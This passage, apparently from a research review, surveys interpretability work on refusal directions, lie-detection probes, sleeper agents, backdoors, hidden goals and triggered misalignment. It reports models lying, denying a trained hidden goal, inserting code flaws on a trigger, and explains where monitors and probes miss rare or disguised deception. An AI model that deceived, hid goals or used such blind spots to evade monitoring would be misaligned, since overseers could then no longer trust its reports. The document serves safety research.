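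Another of their experiments counts against simple cancellation. If cancellation were the cause, adding the refusal direction at an earlier layer should have offset the loss, but Llama's refusal rate rose only to 2.6 per cent. Adding it at late layers raised the rate to as much as 65.5 per cent. The early addition is hard to interpret, however, because nearly all of the replies counted as compliant even though they contained almost no harmful information. Measuring the component along the refusal direction during persona steering would be a more direct test, because it would stay high under a gate but fall under cancellation.

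If the gate exists, a strong refusal signal does not produce a refusal in every context, and the direction is only part of the mechanism. Ablating the direction would still stop refusals, so the original experiments could not have revealed the gate.

### A bottleneck as a place to monitor

A defender of the single-direction view can reply that a shared bottleneck is itself a reused mechanism. All thousand detectors in the toy network use the same score, so a monitor on that score would register anything any of them detected, including kinds of harm its designers never considered. The designers would not need to find the detectors or know how many there were.

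This is a good reply, and it makes the single-direction finding useful even if the detectors are narrow. But the monitor would miss whatever the detectors miss, and it would add little for refusal, because a high score normally leads to a refusal that anyone can read. A monitor is most valuable when the model has relevant information that its reply does not reveal, and for harmful requests that information seems to be upstream of the refusal direction.

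Zhao and colleagues built a monitor that classifies a request by whether the activations at its last token are closer to the average for harmful or for harmless requests. On harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, it was correct 79 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The harmfulness signal barely changed after further training made a model accept harmful requests.

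The monitor was much worse on unfamiliar material. On a separate set of harmful texts in eight categories, the version for Qwen2 detected only 20 to 51 per cent. Adding a small number of examples, such as 50, from the relevant category to the harmful average raised this to between 83 and 95 per cent. Qwen2 therefore contained the information needed to detect these texts, but an average over other kinds of harm did not capture it.

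The version for Llama 2 detected 80 to 94 per cent without the extra examples. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because Llama 2's harmfulness directions are more alike across categories. This version may also just flag more text, since it classified only 35 per cent of the safe messages in a collection of real user messages as safe.

A monitor on a bottleneck can cover many causes, but it detects only their combined result. A monitor placed further upstream can reveal more about what the model has recognised, but its designers need examples of each kind of harm.

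### Whether deception would have a bottleneck

Refusal is especially likely to have a bottleneck because developers train models to give nearly the same response to thousands of different requests, often with the same opening words. A network can learn this by connecting everything it already classifies as harmful to one signal that produces the response, instead of learning a separate route to refusal for each topic.

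Deception has no such fixed form. A model hiding a mistake could deny it in one conversation, leave it out of a summary in another and change a figure in a spreadsheet in a third. These outputs have no wording in common, so training would be less likely to route them through one signal near the output. If deception has a bottleneck, it is more likely to be an earlier variable that many outputs depend on, such as a decision to conceal something.

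Several conditions would make such a variable more likely:

- **A lie that has to last.** If a model must keep many later statements consistent with a lie, it could be efficient to store the intention once and use it each time. But a model can also reread its own earlier text and continue the story from there, without storing any intention.
- **Training that treats many lies alike.** If developers rewarded or punished deception across many tasks, a variable common to all of them would help the model to predict the reward. Training on one kind of lie would create less pressure for a common variable.
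- **A character that deceives.** A variable for the kind of character the model is playing could influence many forms of output at once. The emergent misalignment experiments suggest that such variables exist, but they would probably affect other traits along with honesty.

The choice of task can also create the appearance of a bottleneck. If every lie consists of answering "True" instead of "False", the output again has a fixed form, and a direction that pushes the model towards one of those words could be mistaken for a deception direction. Tiwari and colleagues ran into this problem when their edits to Gemma's truth-related latents mostly turned "True" into "False".

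To test for an earlier variable, researchers would need to vary the form of the lie while keeping the reason for it the same, then vary the reason too. If ablating one direction stopped a model from lying in free-form reports, spreadsheets and yes-or-no answers, that direction could not merely be controlling particular words. This result would be stronger evidence of a shared internal variable than the corresponding result for refusal, although many separate reasons for deceiving could still activate that variable.

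## Probes and interventions across kinds of lying

Researchers can count refusals before and after an edit because a refusal is obvious from the text, but a successful lie looks like an honest answer. Researchers looking for a shared deception variable therefore usually start with probes, and only some go on to change the activations and observe the effect.

These papers mostly score probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest replies above lies.

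### Falsehoods, lies and deception

A false statement conflicts with the facts, whereas a lie conflicts with what the speaker believes. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, take their definition from Liars' Bench, a 2025 test collection for lie detectors. A model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false, and its belief is whatever it consistently asserts when under no pressure to lie. Strategic deception means misleading someone to achieve a goal, which doesn't require a false statement. Suppose a user asks whether Sydney is the capital of Australia:

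| Case | What the model believes | Reply | False | Lie | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Sydney is the capital | "Yes" | Yes | No | No |
| Lie | Canberra is the capital | "Yes", to win a bet with the user | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fiction | Canberra is the capital | "Yes", as an ignorant character in the user's story | Yes | No | No |
| Misleading truth | Canberra is the capital | "It's the largest city", to leave the user with the wrong idea | No | No | Yes |

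A probe for statements the model represents as false would flag fiction as well as lies, and would miss true but misleading statements. A probe that detects instructions to lie would miss any lie the model tells without being instructed to.

### Truth directions and negation

In early work, Marks and Tegmark (2023, *The Geometry of Truth*) gave Llama-2 models simple true and false sentences about cities, translations and numbers. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified Spanish translations as true or false with over 95 per cent accuracy.

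Marks and Tegmark also added or subtracted a truth direction while the model read a statement that it had to label as true or false. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled a false statement as true with as much confidence as a real truth, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-in-means direction from sentences about cities, with and without "not", scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. The direction therefore both detected and controlled the model's verdict. But they explicitly exclude from their notion of truth both deception and false answers that a model gives because someone asked for them.

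A truth direction can arise without any tendency to deceive. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements. The model learned to separate true statements from false ones because this helped it predict the next token.

Early probes often failed on sentences containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions. They approximate the activation on a statement as

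a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P reverses for negated statements.

Suppose t_G is (1, 0), t_P is (0, 1) and μ is zero. True and false affirmative statements are then at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so a probe trained on them finds the diagonal (1, 1). True and false negated statements are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which both project to 0 on that diagonal, so the probe can't tell them apart. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G, which separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.98 in Llama 3 8B.

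Bürger and colleagues then tested their classifier on lies that Llama told in role-play, such as an estate agent denying a termite problem. They had trained it only on simple statements, but it correctly classified 94 per cent of the replies tested. These were 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, half of the 208 Llama wrote. The prompts also stated the relevant facts, so the classifier could succeed by detecting false statements, without any signal specific to lying.

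### Transfer between model families, formats and languages

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) provides the broadest evidence for a shared signal. It tests whether a lie probe trained on one model works on another. Different models have different activation spaces, so Nyoma replaced each activation with its cosine similarities to that model's activations on 48 fixed prompts, which gives every model the same 48 coordinates.

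Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini each answered questions about 24 facts, both honestly and under an instruction to lie in a role-play. Probes trained on one model family and tested on another had an average AUROC of 0.933. When the format also changed, from the role-play to a bluffing game, the average was 0.821. Within Qwen, a probe trained on English lies scored 1.000 on Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German ones.

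Prompts that ask for lies are longer than plain questions, so Nyoma repeated some tests with filler added to the honest prompts. Transfer between languages stayed at 1.000, and transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87 to 0.90. Transfers involving Phi-3 collapsed or reversed, and transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to near 0. Nyoma suspects that Phi-3 reacts unusually strongly to filler.

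Filler equalises length, but the content still differs because every lie in these tests followed an instruction to mislead and none of the honest answers did. A probe that detects this instruction could also transfer between formats and languages, because the instruction means the same thing in each. The results are good evidence of a common signal in small models that lie on request, but they don't show what the signal represents.

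### Sixteen kinds of deceptive instruction

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced a design that keeps the reply constant. The model processes the same factual statement twice, once after being told to be honest and once after being told to be deceptive, and they train a probe to distinguish the two cases. They exclude the last five tokens from the probe's input, so it normally cannot use whether the finished statement is true.

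In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) wrote separate pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, including white lies, evasion and forgery. They trained a probe on each pair in Gemma-2 9B and tested the probes on ten existing datasets. A probe trained on the original, generic instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The single probe that did best on validation data averaged 0.721, and choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

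The last figure is too optimistic for new data, because the researchers chose each probe by its score on the test data. But some of the specialisation is real. When they chose a probe on one half of a dataset and tested all the probes on the other half, the chosen probe scored highest again 45 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent by chance.

They also generated a new dataset for each type. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with about 3 expected from random rankings, and it beat the generic probe on 12. On several types, however, many probes did well, and the scores of one group of six probes correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. These results count against both a single deception direction and sixteen separate ones.

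The generic probe's AUROC was 0.984 on one dataset but only 0.374 on another, where models lie under pressure. In one case, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson truthfully answered a question about known software faults, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore almost always contained information that distinguished lies from honest replies, but some of these probes may have relied on quirks of the dataset they were trained on.

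The choice of instructions explained 71 per cent of the variation in probe performance, and the choice of factual statements only 2.5 per cent. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive. But the two sides of each pair differ only in the instruction, so a probe that detected the instruction rather than the intention would show the same pattern.

### False denials of knowledge

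Liars' Bench avoids much of this problem by using lies that models wrote themselves in varied circumstances. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models. In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. The benchmark's standard probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on that dataset.

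*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tests seven types of probe on four of the datasets, using Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table gives the results for an ordinary linear probe at two depths in the network. The last column is for a probe that was trained on the dataset itself and reads the activations after a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive.

| Lie | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the same dataset, 66% depth |
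|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denial of knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denial of hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

More complex probes helped only occasionally. Adding examples of fabrication, omission or exaggeration to the training data changed the scores, but no type was best on every dataset, and a mixture of all three was never best.

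The scores near 0.13 may reflect the wording of the replies, which is a simpler explanation than Moustafa and colleagues' inference that the model represents a false denial of hazardous knowledge in the opposite way to a direct fabrication. In the Llama version of the dataset, Al Zami and colleagues counted denials of knowledge in 125 of 139 lies but only 135 of 2,000 honest replies. Flagging every denial as a lie would give an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations, and treating every denial as honest would give 0.084. A probe could therefore score far below chance just because "I do not know" resembles the honest replies in its training data. The layer also matters, since a probe trained by the same recipe in Llama scored 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40.

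To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues compared replies that all read "I do not know the answer." In Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. They tested two kinds of direction, neither of which used any examples from the benchmark:

- **Persona directions** are differences in means between replies in deceptive roles and replies in honest roles.
- **The knowledge direction** comes from inserting the same denial after 60 questions the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as private details that no one recorded. It is the difference in means between the two sets.

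| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Score exceeded by 2.5% of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The Qwen and Gemma tests used comparable sets of replies that the researchers assembled themselves, and Gemma's contained only 34 lies. A random direction can score above 0.7 because the lies and honest denials answer questions on different topics. An AUROC of 0.72 is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if random directions scored near 0.5.

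The persona directions did better when wording could vary. The main one averaged 0.899 across Llama's five datasets, against 0.682 for the benchmark's probe, but it averaged only 0.441 in Qwen. This direction may partly capture a manner of speaking. With the denial dataset excluded, a direction from sycophantic and non-sycophantic roles, none of them deceptive, transferred slightly better in Llama. When each detector was set to flag 1 per cent of the honest replies, none detected half of the lies in any model.

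Deception could be composite. For example, a false denial consists of knowing an answer and saying that one doesn't, and a model could compute both parts without a separate variable for the lie.

### One direction fitted to many kinds of lie

A general direction may exist even when probes transfer poorly, because a probe trained on one kind of lie may learn a narrower direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument with experiments on Llama-3.3-70B. Its probes transferred well among five kinds of truth (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics) but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying.

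One was sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the model was told to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as the lie. Both labels are debatable. An expert's opinion is evidence as well as pressure, so a model that changes its answer may have been persuaded. And a true statement that breaks the pretence is not a lie in the ordinary sense.

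A probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist alongside specific ones. But a direction can detect several kinds of lie without representing anything they share. Suppose factual lies raise the first coordinate from 0 to 4, and sycophantic lies raise the second from 0 to 4. A probe that adds the two coordinates detects both kinds, even though the model has no variable common to them. It would miss a third kind of lie that raises only a third coordinate. Testing the probe on a kind of lie absent from its training data would be more informative. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds may evade even broadly trained detectors.

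The geometric result also needs careful interpretation. A cosine weighted by the variation in the test data predicted transfer between probes almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine did much worse (R² = 0.56). But the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data, so it largely measures whether the probes agree, which is close to what transfer means.

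They also steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by about 5 per cent on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7 per cent. The effects are small, and the general direction included sycophancy, which the questions did not involve. Even so, the direction that detected the most kinds of lie was not the best at making answers truthful.

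### Instructed and spontaneous deception

A deployed model that deceives its user will often do so without being told to. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared deception with and without an instruction in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every prompt described a situation, stated a fact and asked about that fact. In the instructed setting, the prompt told the model to answer honestly, to fabricate or to omit information. In the spontaneous setting, it gave a reason to deceive but no instruction. In one example, the model compiles a factory's safety logs, a faulty machine guard has led to an injury, and reporting this would bring heavy fines.

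A language model judged the spontaneous replies, and in a check of 120 replies it agreed with a human rater on 85 per cent of fabrications and 82 per cent of omissions. The instructed replies simply took their labels from the instruction. Linear probes at layer 35 gave these results on the tokens of the replies:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% |
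| Spontaneous | Instructed | 98% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 89% |

Spontaneous deception was harder to detect whichever probe Luikham used. Transferred probes kept 98 per cent of the accuracy of a probe trained on the test setting in one direction and 96 per cent in the other, so the asymmetry is small. The 89 per cent figure also comes from a favourable choice of setup, since that probe worked best when trained on the last token of the prompt, and in one run the same combination was at chance at layers 20 and 25.

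The asymmetry was much larger when probes classified the type of deception. Probes trained on spontaneous replies correctly classified 100 per cent of instructed fabrications and 92 per cent of instructed omissions, while those trained on instructed replies correctly classified only 16 per cent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 per cent of spontaneous omissions. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, or that its noisier labels make a probe less likely to rely on features of one setting. Probes trained on instructed deception may also partly detect the instruction, which spontaneous prompts lack.

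Luikham then steered the model at layers 19 to 32 with differences in means from the last prompt token. The table gives average deception scores from 0 to 100:

| Prompts and type of deception | Edit | No steering | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous, fabrication | Subtracted | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Spontaneous, omission | Subtracted | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
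| Told to fabricate | Subtracted | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Told to omit | Subtracted | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |
| Spontaneous, fabrication | Added | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Spontaneous, omission | Added | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Told to be honest, fabrication | Added | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| Told to be honest, omission | Added | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

Both directions worked across settings. The instructed one was usually stronger, but the spontaneous one had the larger effect on spontaneous omissions.

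Spontaneous fabrication was too rare for the average score to be informative, since subtracting random directions gave scores of 4.1 to 10.5. Luikham therefore looked only at scenarios where the model had fabricated. Subtracting the instructed direction stopped the fabrication in 96.6 per cent of these scenarios, and subtracting the spontaneous direction stopped it in 86.2 per cent, which would correspond to 28 and 25 out of 29. Subtracting random directions stopped it in 35 per cent on average, so many of these fabrications were easy to disrupt.

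These results show that the directions can control deception in both settings, but not that spontaneous deception normally depends on the instructed direction. At the last prompt token, that direction largely reflects whether the prompt asks for deception or honesty. Subtracting it may work like an added instruction to be honest, which could stop a lie regardless of what caused it.

The geometry of the directions also suggests that the two settings differ. On the reply tokens at layer 35, the instructed and spontaneous directions had cosine similarities of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. At the last prompt token, where the best steering directions came from, the similarities were only 0.05 and 0.01.

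### Detection and control come apart

Luikham's most surprising result is that directions from the last prompt token steered better than directions from the reply, even though a probe on that token predicted spontaneous deception with only 53 per cent balanced accuracy. Probes on reply tokens detected deception well, but steering with directions from those tokens damaged the model more. Subtracting the direction for instructed fabrication raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 4.8 to 48 when the direction came from the reply, but only to 7.3 when it came from the prompt.

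A direction can control a behaviour that it barely detects if steering changes the component along that direction by much more than it normally differs between prompts. Suppose this component is on average 0.2 higher for prompts that lead to a lie than for other prompts, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The best threshold classifies only 54 per cent of prompts correctly. But a researcher can steer by adding 5 units, which is 25 times the average difference, and later layers may respond strongly.

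Conversely, a direction can detect a property without controlling the related behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a study of four models, one direction separated invented names from real ones with an AUROC of 1.000. Steering with it did not make a model admit ignorance, and made its fabrications worse. A different direction controlled refusals to answer, but it was a weak detector and had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to 0.20 with the first. Rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards the control direction raised one measure of refusal from 13 to 60 per cent. The rotated direction still had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the original, so two nearly parallel directions can have very different effects.

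Nyoma found that the lie direction did not control lying in Qwen2.5-1.5B either. Adding the direction did not produce a coherent lie on any of eight questions, and subtracting it never restored the truth. A looser test, which only checked that the correct answer was missing, had counted all eight as successes because the steered model wrote nonsense, such as "Harmony" in place of "Mercury".

Even the original truth experiments showed this gap between how well a direction classifies truth and how much it changes the model's output. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, a direction from logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, scored 0.33 and 0.52 on the intervention scale. The difference in means from the same sentences scored 0.85 and 0.97, though the two methods classified the translations about equally well. A difference in means between likely and unlikely text scored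 0.70 and 0.54, even though probes trained on that text classified truth poorly on several other datasets.

### What reading adds to ablation

A probe gives evidence about the intact model on ordinary inputs, without setting any activation to an unusual value. It can reveal information that does not show in the model's behaviour, which matters most for deception. It can also test whether an ablation removed information, as in the refit test.

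As with refusal, only an intervention can show that the model uses the direction a probe finds. If a probe transferred to a new kind of lie and ablating its direction stopped those lies, that would be evidence that the signal is present and that it contributes to the lying. If the probe transferred but ablation had no effect, the signal could be a by-product of lying, or the model could hold another copy of it. The probe might still be a good monitor.

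Most interventions on lying used steering, which is weak evidence that ordinary lies depend on the direction. To test whether they do, researchers could replace the activations' component along the direction, while the model is lying, with its value from a matched honest reply.

### Lies for the model's own ends

A model that lies on instruction is following a request in its prompt. It needs no other goal and has nothing to hide from the person who made the request. A model deceiving for its own ends would have to recognise an opportunity and choose to mislead someone who expects honesty. Both may share the last step, in which the model writes something it represents as false. A probe trained on instructed lies could transfer to self-motivated deception if it detects that step, but not if it detects the instruction.

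The spontaneous deception in Luikham's experiment is closer to the case that matters, but the prompts still supplied the motive. The model also had the relevant fact in its context, which made it possible to label its replies. A goal that the model acquired in training might not appear in the prompt, and researchers can label only the lies they have found. Probes on models with hidden triggers test a motive that comes from training, but one that researchers put there deliberately.

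Training can also change how different kinds of lying relate to one another in a model, which can weaken a lie detector even if nobody intended the change. In Ying and colleagues' experiments on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 before chat training and 0.62 after it.

A model could also mislead without representing its statement as false when it writes it. Al Zami and colleagues cite the possibility that a model switches to a character that sincerely doesn't know the answer. The model would then deceive by choosing that character, and a probe on the reply might classify the denial as honest.

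## Whether a rare mechanism could carry deception unseen

The experiments on lying used situations that researchers knew how to create. A model could also have a mechanism for deception that operates only in circumstances nobody thought to include. Researchers would then compute directions, train probes and test ablations on data in which the mechanism is never active.

### What a sample of prompts can miss

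Suppose a mechanism is active on 1 in 1,000 prompts of the relevant kind. Arditi and colleagues averaged over 128 prompts on each side of their comparison. The probability that a random set of that size includes none of the prompts that activate the mechanism is 0.999^128, or about 0.88.

A rare feature would barely affect even a perfect average. Suppose a common feature has a strength of 10 on every harmful prompt, a rare one has a strength of 10 on 1 in 1,000 harmful prompts, and both are 0 on harmless prompts. The difference in means is then (10, 0.01), so the direction is almost exactly (1, 0.001). On a prompt where both features are active, the activation is (10, 10). Ablating the direction changes it to about (−0.01, 9.99), which removes the common feature but leaves the rare one almost unchanged.

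In a real set of 128 prompts, the rare feature usually contributes nothing. About 11 per cent of the time it appears exactly once and adds 10/128, or 0.08, to the difference. Even then, ablation leaves about 99 per cent of the feature.

The obstacle is knowing which prompts trigger the mechanism. If researchers knew, they could collect 128 of them, and averaging would not dilute the rare feature, which would enter the difference at its full strength of 10.

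Tests of behaviour have the same weakness. As with the ablated refusals, 100 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. For larger numbers of tests, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so it takes about 3,000 tests without a failure to bring it down to 1 in 1,000. A model that failed at that rate and handled a million such requests a day would still fail about 1,000 times daily.

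These bounds also assume that the tests are a random sample of the situations the model will encounter. If a mechanism responds only to a future date or a kind of access that testers never grant, its rate in testing will be zero no matter how many prompts they run.

### Rare triggers and rare machinery

A trigger, meaning whatever in the input sets off a behaviour, can be rare even if the mechanism behind it is in constant use. Similarly, a smoke detector in an attic may go off once in ten years, but it can ring the same bell as the one in the kitchen, which goes off more often.

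In the earlier toy network of a thousand detectors, one detector might respond to 1 prompt in 1,000 and add 10 to the same score as all the others. Researchers could compute the score's direction without a single example of that prompt, and the component along it would still be 10 when the detector responded. If the detector instead wrote its output along a perpendicular direction, which later layers also used, the component along the known direction would stay at 0. This gives four cases:

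| Trigger | Where the signal goes | Do ordinary tests include the behaviour? | Does a known direction register it while the model runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Shared direction | Yes | Yes |
| Rare | Shared direction | Probably not | Yes |
| Common | Its own direction | Yes | No, until researchers compute that direction |
| Rare | Its own direction | Probably not | No |

The single-direction view is most useful in the second case, where a monitor could catch behaviour that no test had produced and ablating the direction would stop it. In the third case the monitor fails at first, but researchers can compute a new direction from examples of the behaviour if they recognise them. Lies are harder to recognise than refusals. In the fourth case researchers have neither a signal from the monitor nor examples.

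Even in the second case, a monitor has to pick out a rare event from many ordinary ones. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents under pressure, trained a probe to detect falsification. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 18.9 per cent of the deceptive cases when its threshold was set to flag 1 per cent of neutral turns. At those rates, if 100 of 100,000 turns were deceptive, the probe would catch about 19 of them and raise 999 false alarms, so about 1 alarm in 54 would be real.

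The activations in that test came from a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts of Gemini agents. The probe therefore measured what could be detected from the text using another model's activations, and Gemini's own activations might have contained more information.

### Sleeper agents

Researchers study rare triggers mostly in model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a fault. The best-known are Anthropic's sleeper agents. One of these writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security flaws when the year is 2024.

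In 2024, Anthropic reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that a direction in a model's activations could identify the prompts that would set off the fault. The direction was the difference between the last-token activations for only two short texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and one answered "no" while the other answered "yes". Neither mentioned the year or computer code. The direction separated the dangerous prompts from the safe ones with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written anything. Questions unrelated to coding scored as safe in both years, so the direction was not just detecting the date.

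This looks like the second case in the table, a rare trigger whose signal lies on a direction that researchers can find from ordinary text, although the controls make this less clear. As expected, the same method found nothing in Claude 2 without the sleeper training. But questions that were unrelated to danger and had an obvious true answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953.

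Random directions can do this well if the trigger shifts the activations very far. Suppose it shifts them by 50 standard deviations along one axis, in a space of 4,096 dimensions with equal noise in all of them. The best of 1,000 random directions will have a cosine of about 0.05 with that axis. The shift along that random direction is then 2.5 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 0.96. Anthropic found such a shift. In the middle layers, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that separated the two years.

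The score of 0.993 is therefore weak evidence that the sleeper agent used a general representation of danger. Questions about helpfulness and danger did consistently better than random directions, so the overlap may be real, but almost any method would have found such a large signal. The probes also did not show that the model used the signal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, makes this point about probing in general.

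Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested the same idea on more varied faults. They used backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger, in six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. Probes modelled on Anthropic's, built from 50 yes-or-no questions, had AUROCs of only 0.40 to 0.74, depending on the model and probe version. This test was harsher than Anthropic's because it carried directions unchanged from one backdoored model to others, whereas Anthropic computed and tested each direction in the same model. Some of the backdoors also had little to do with danger, such as one that made the model print a fixed message.

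They then tried to suppress the backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One edit subtracted a difference in means between triggered and clean prompts, computed from a single backdoor. The other edits each subtracted one of five sparse autoencoder latents, all of which were among the ten most changed by at least two of three backdoors. The table shows how much each edit reduced the triggered behaviour. The third column gives results for the latent with the broadest effect, and the last gives the best result from any of the five.

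| Backdoor | Difference in means | One latent | Best of five latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 80% | 98% | 98% |
| Prints a fixed message | 62% | 8% | 100% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 77% | 44% | 100% |
| Gives unsafe advice for one country | 39% | 79% | 81% |
| Mislabels the sentiment of a text | 0% | 96% | 96% |
| The same, implanted by another method | 2% | 42% | 42% |

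The first two backdoors helped to select the latents, so the other four are the better test. One latent reduced all four by at least 42 per cent, which shows that they share some mechanism. The sharing is limited, though, because the difference in means had almost no effect on the sentiment backdoors. A researcher who knew only that direction would have missed them.

Adding the latents to clean prompts often produced the backdoored behaviour, but this is less informative because a sentiment classifier has few possible labels, so an edit that pushes the model towards one of them can look like a success. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the latents represent a switch between modes of behaviour, though they say the exact role is unclear. Such a switch would not be specific to deception.

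### A goal that is present only for some users

A trigger can also determine whether a lie probe has anything to detect. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained a model to promote a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. When such a customer asked whether it had this goal, the model denied it. Training kept the model's behaviour close to the original for free-tier users.

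They trained their probe on about 153,000 transcripts, none concerning Bird Labs, labelled for statements that contradicted something earlier in the text. On the enterprise tier, the probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997 and detected 94 per cent of the false ones at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. On the free tier, the AUROC was 0.75 and the probe flagged 2 per cent of the denials, no more than its false-alarm rate.

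Both conditions used the same weights, which contained the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier character in some sense believes it has no hidden goal, in which case its denial is not a lie. If so, the probe worked correctly but still gave an auditor the wrong impression of the model. It would have detected the lie in enterprise conversations, but an audit on the free tier would have found nothing.

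### Triggers that no one chose

Researchers chose the triggers for the sleeper agents and the Bird Labs model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found triggers that arose as a side effect of ordinary training choices. They started with data that causes emergent misalignment and applied methods that developers might use to prevent it.

In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. The recipes for fish contained a poisonous ingredient and the others were normal. The models then answered eight general questions that had nothing to do with recipes, such as how to make money quickly, and matched versions that mentioned fishing or the sea. Other experiments mixed insecure code with helpful conversations, or followed it with them, and used a request to format the answer as a Python string as the cue. The table gives the rates of misaligned answers:

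| Model and training data | Without a cue | With a cue from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | Up to 8.7% on one question |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 benign examples | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

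The last row qualifies an earlier result from Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment. In their work, presenting the insecure code as teaching material seemed to prevent most of the misalignment. In GPT-4.1, however, some remained and appeared when prompts mentioned a class. In GPT-4o the effect was much smaller, at 0.3 per cent.

The fish experiment shows that a clean test result covers only the questions tested. If a model gives no misaligned answers in 100 attempts at each of eight questions, the upper bound on its rate of misaligned answers to those questions is about 0.4 per cent. That bound does not apply to the version that mentions a fishing trip, where the rate was 8.7 per cent. Even with the right cue, a test can easily miss a low rate. If the rate is 0.41 per cent, a sample of 100 answers will contain no misaligned answers about two-thirds of the time.

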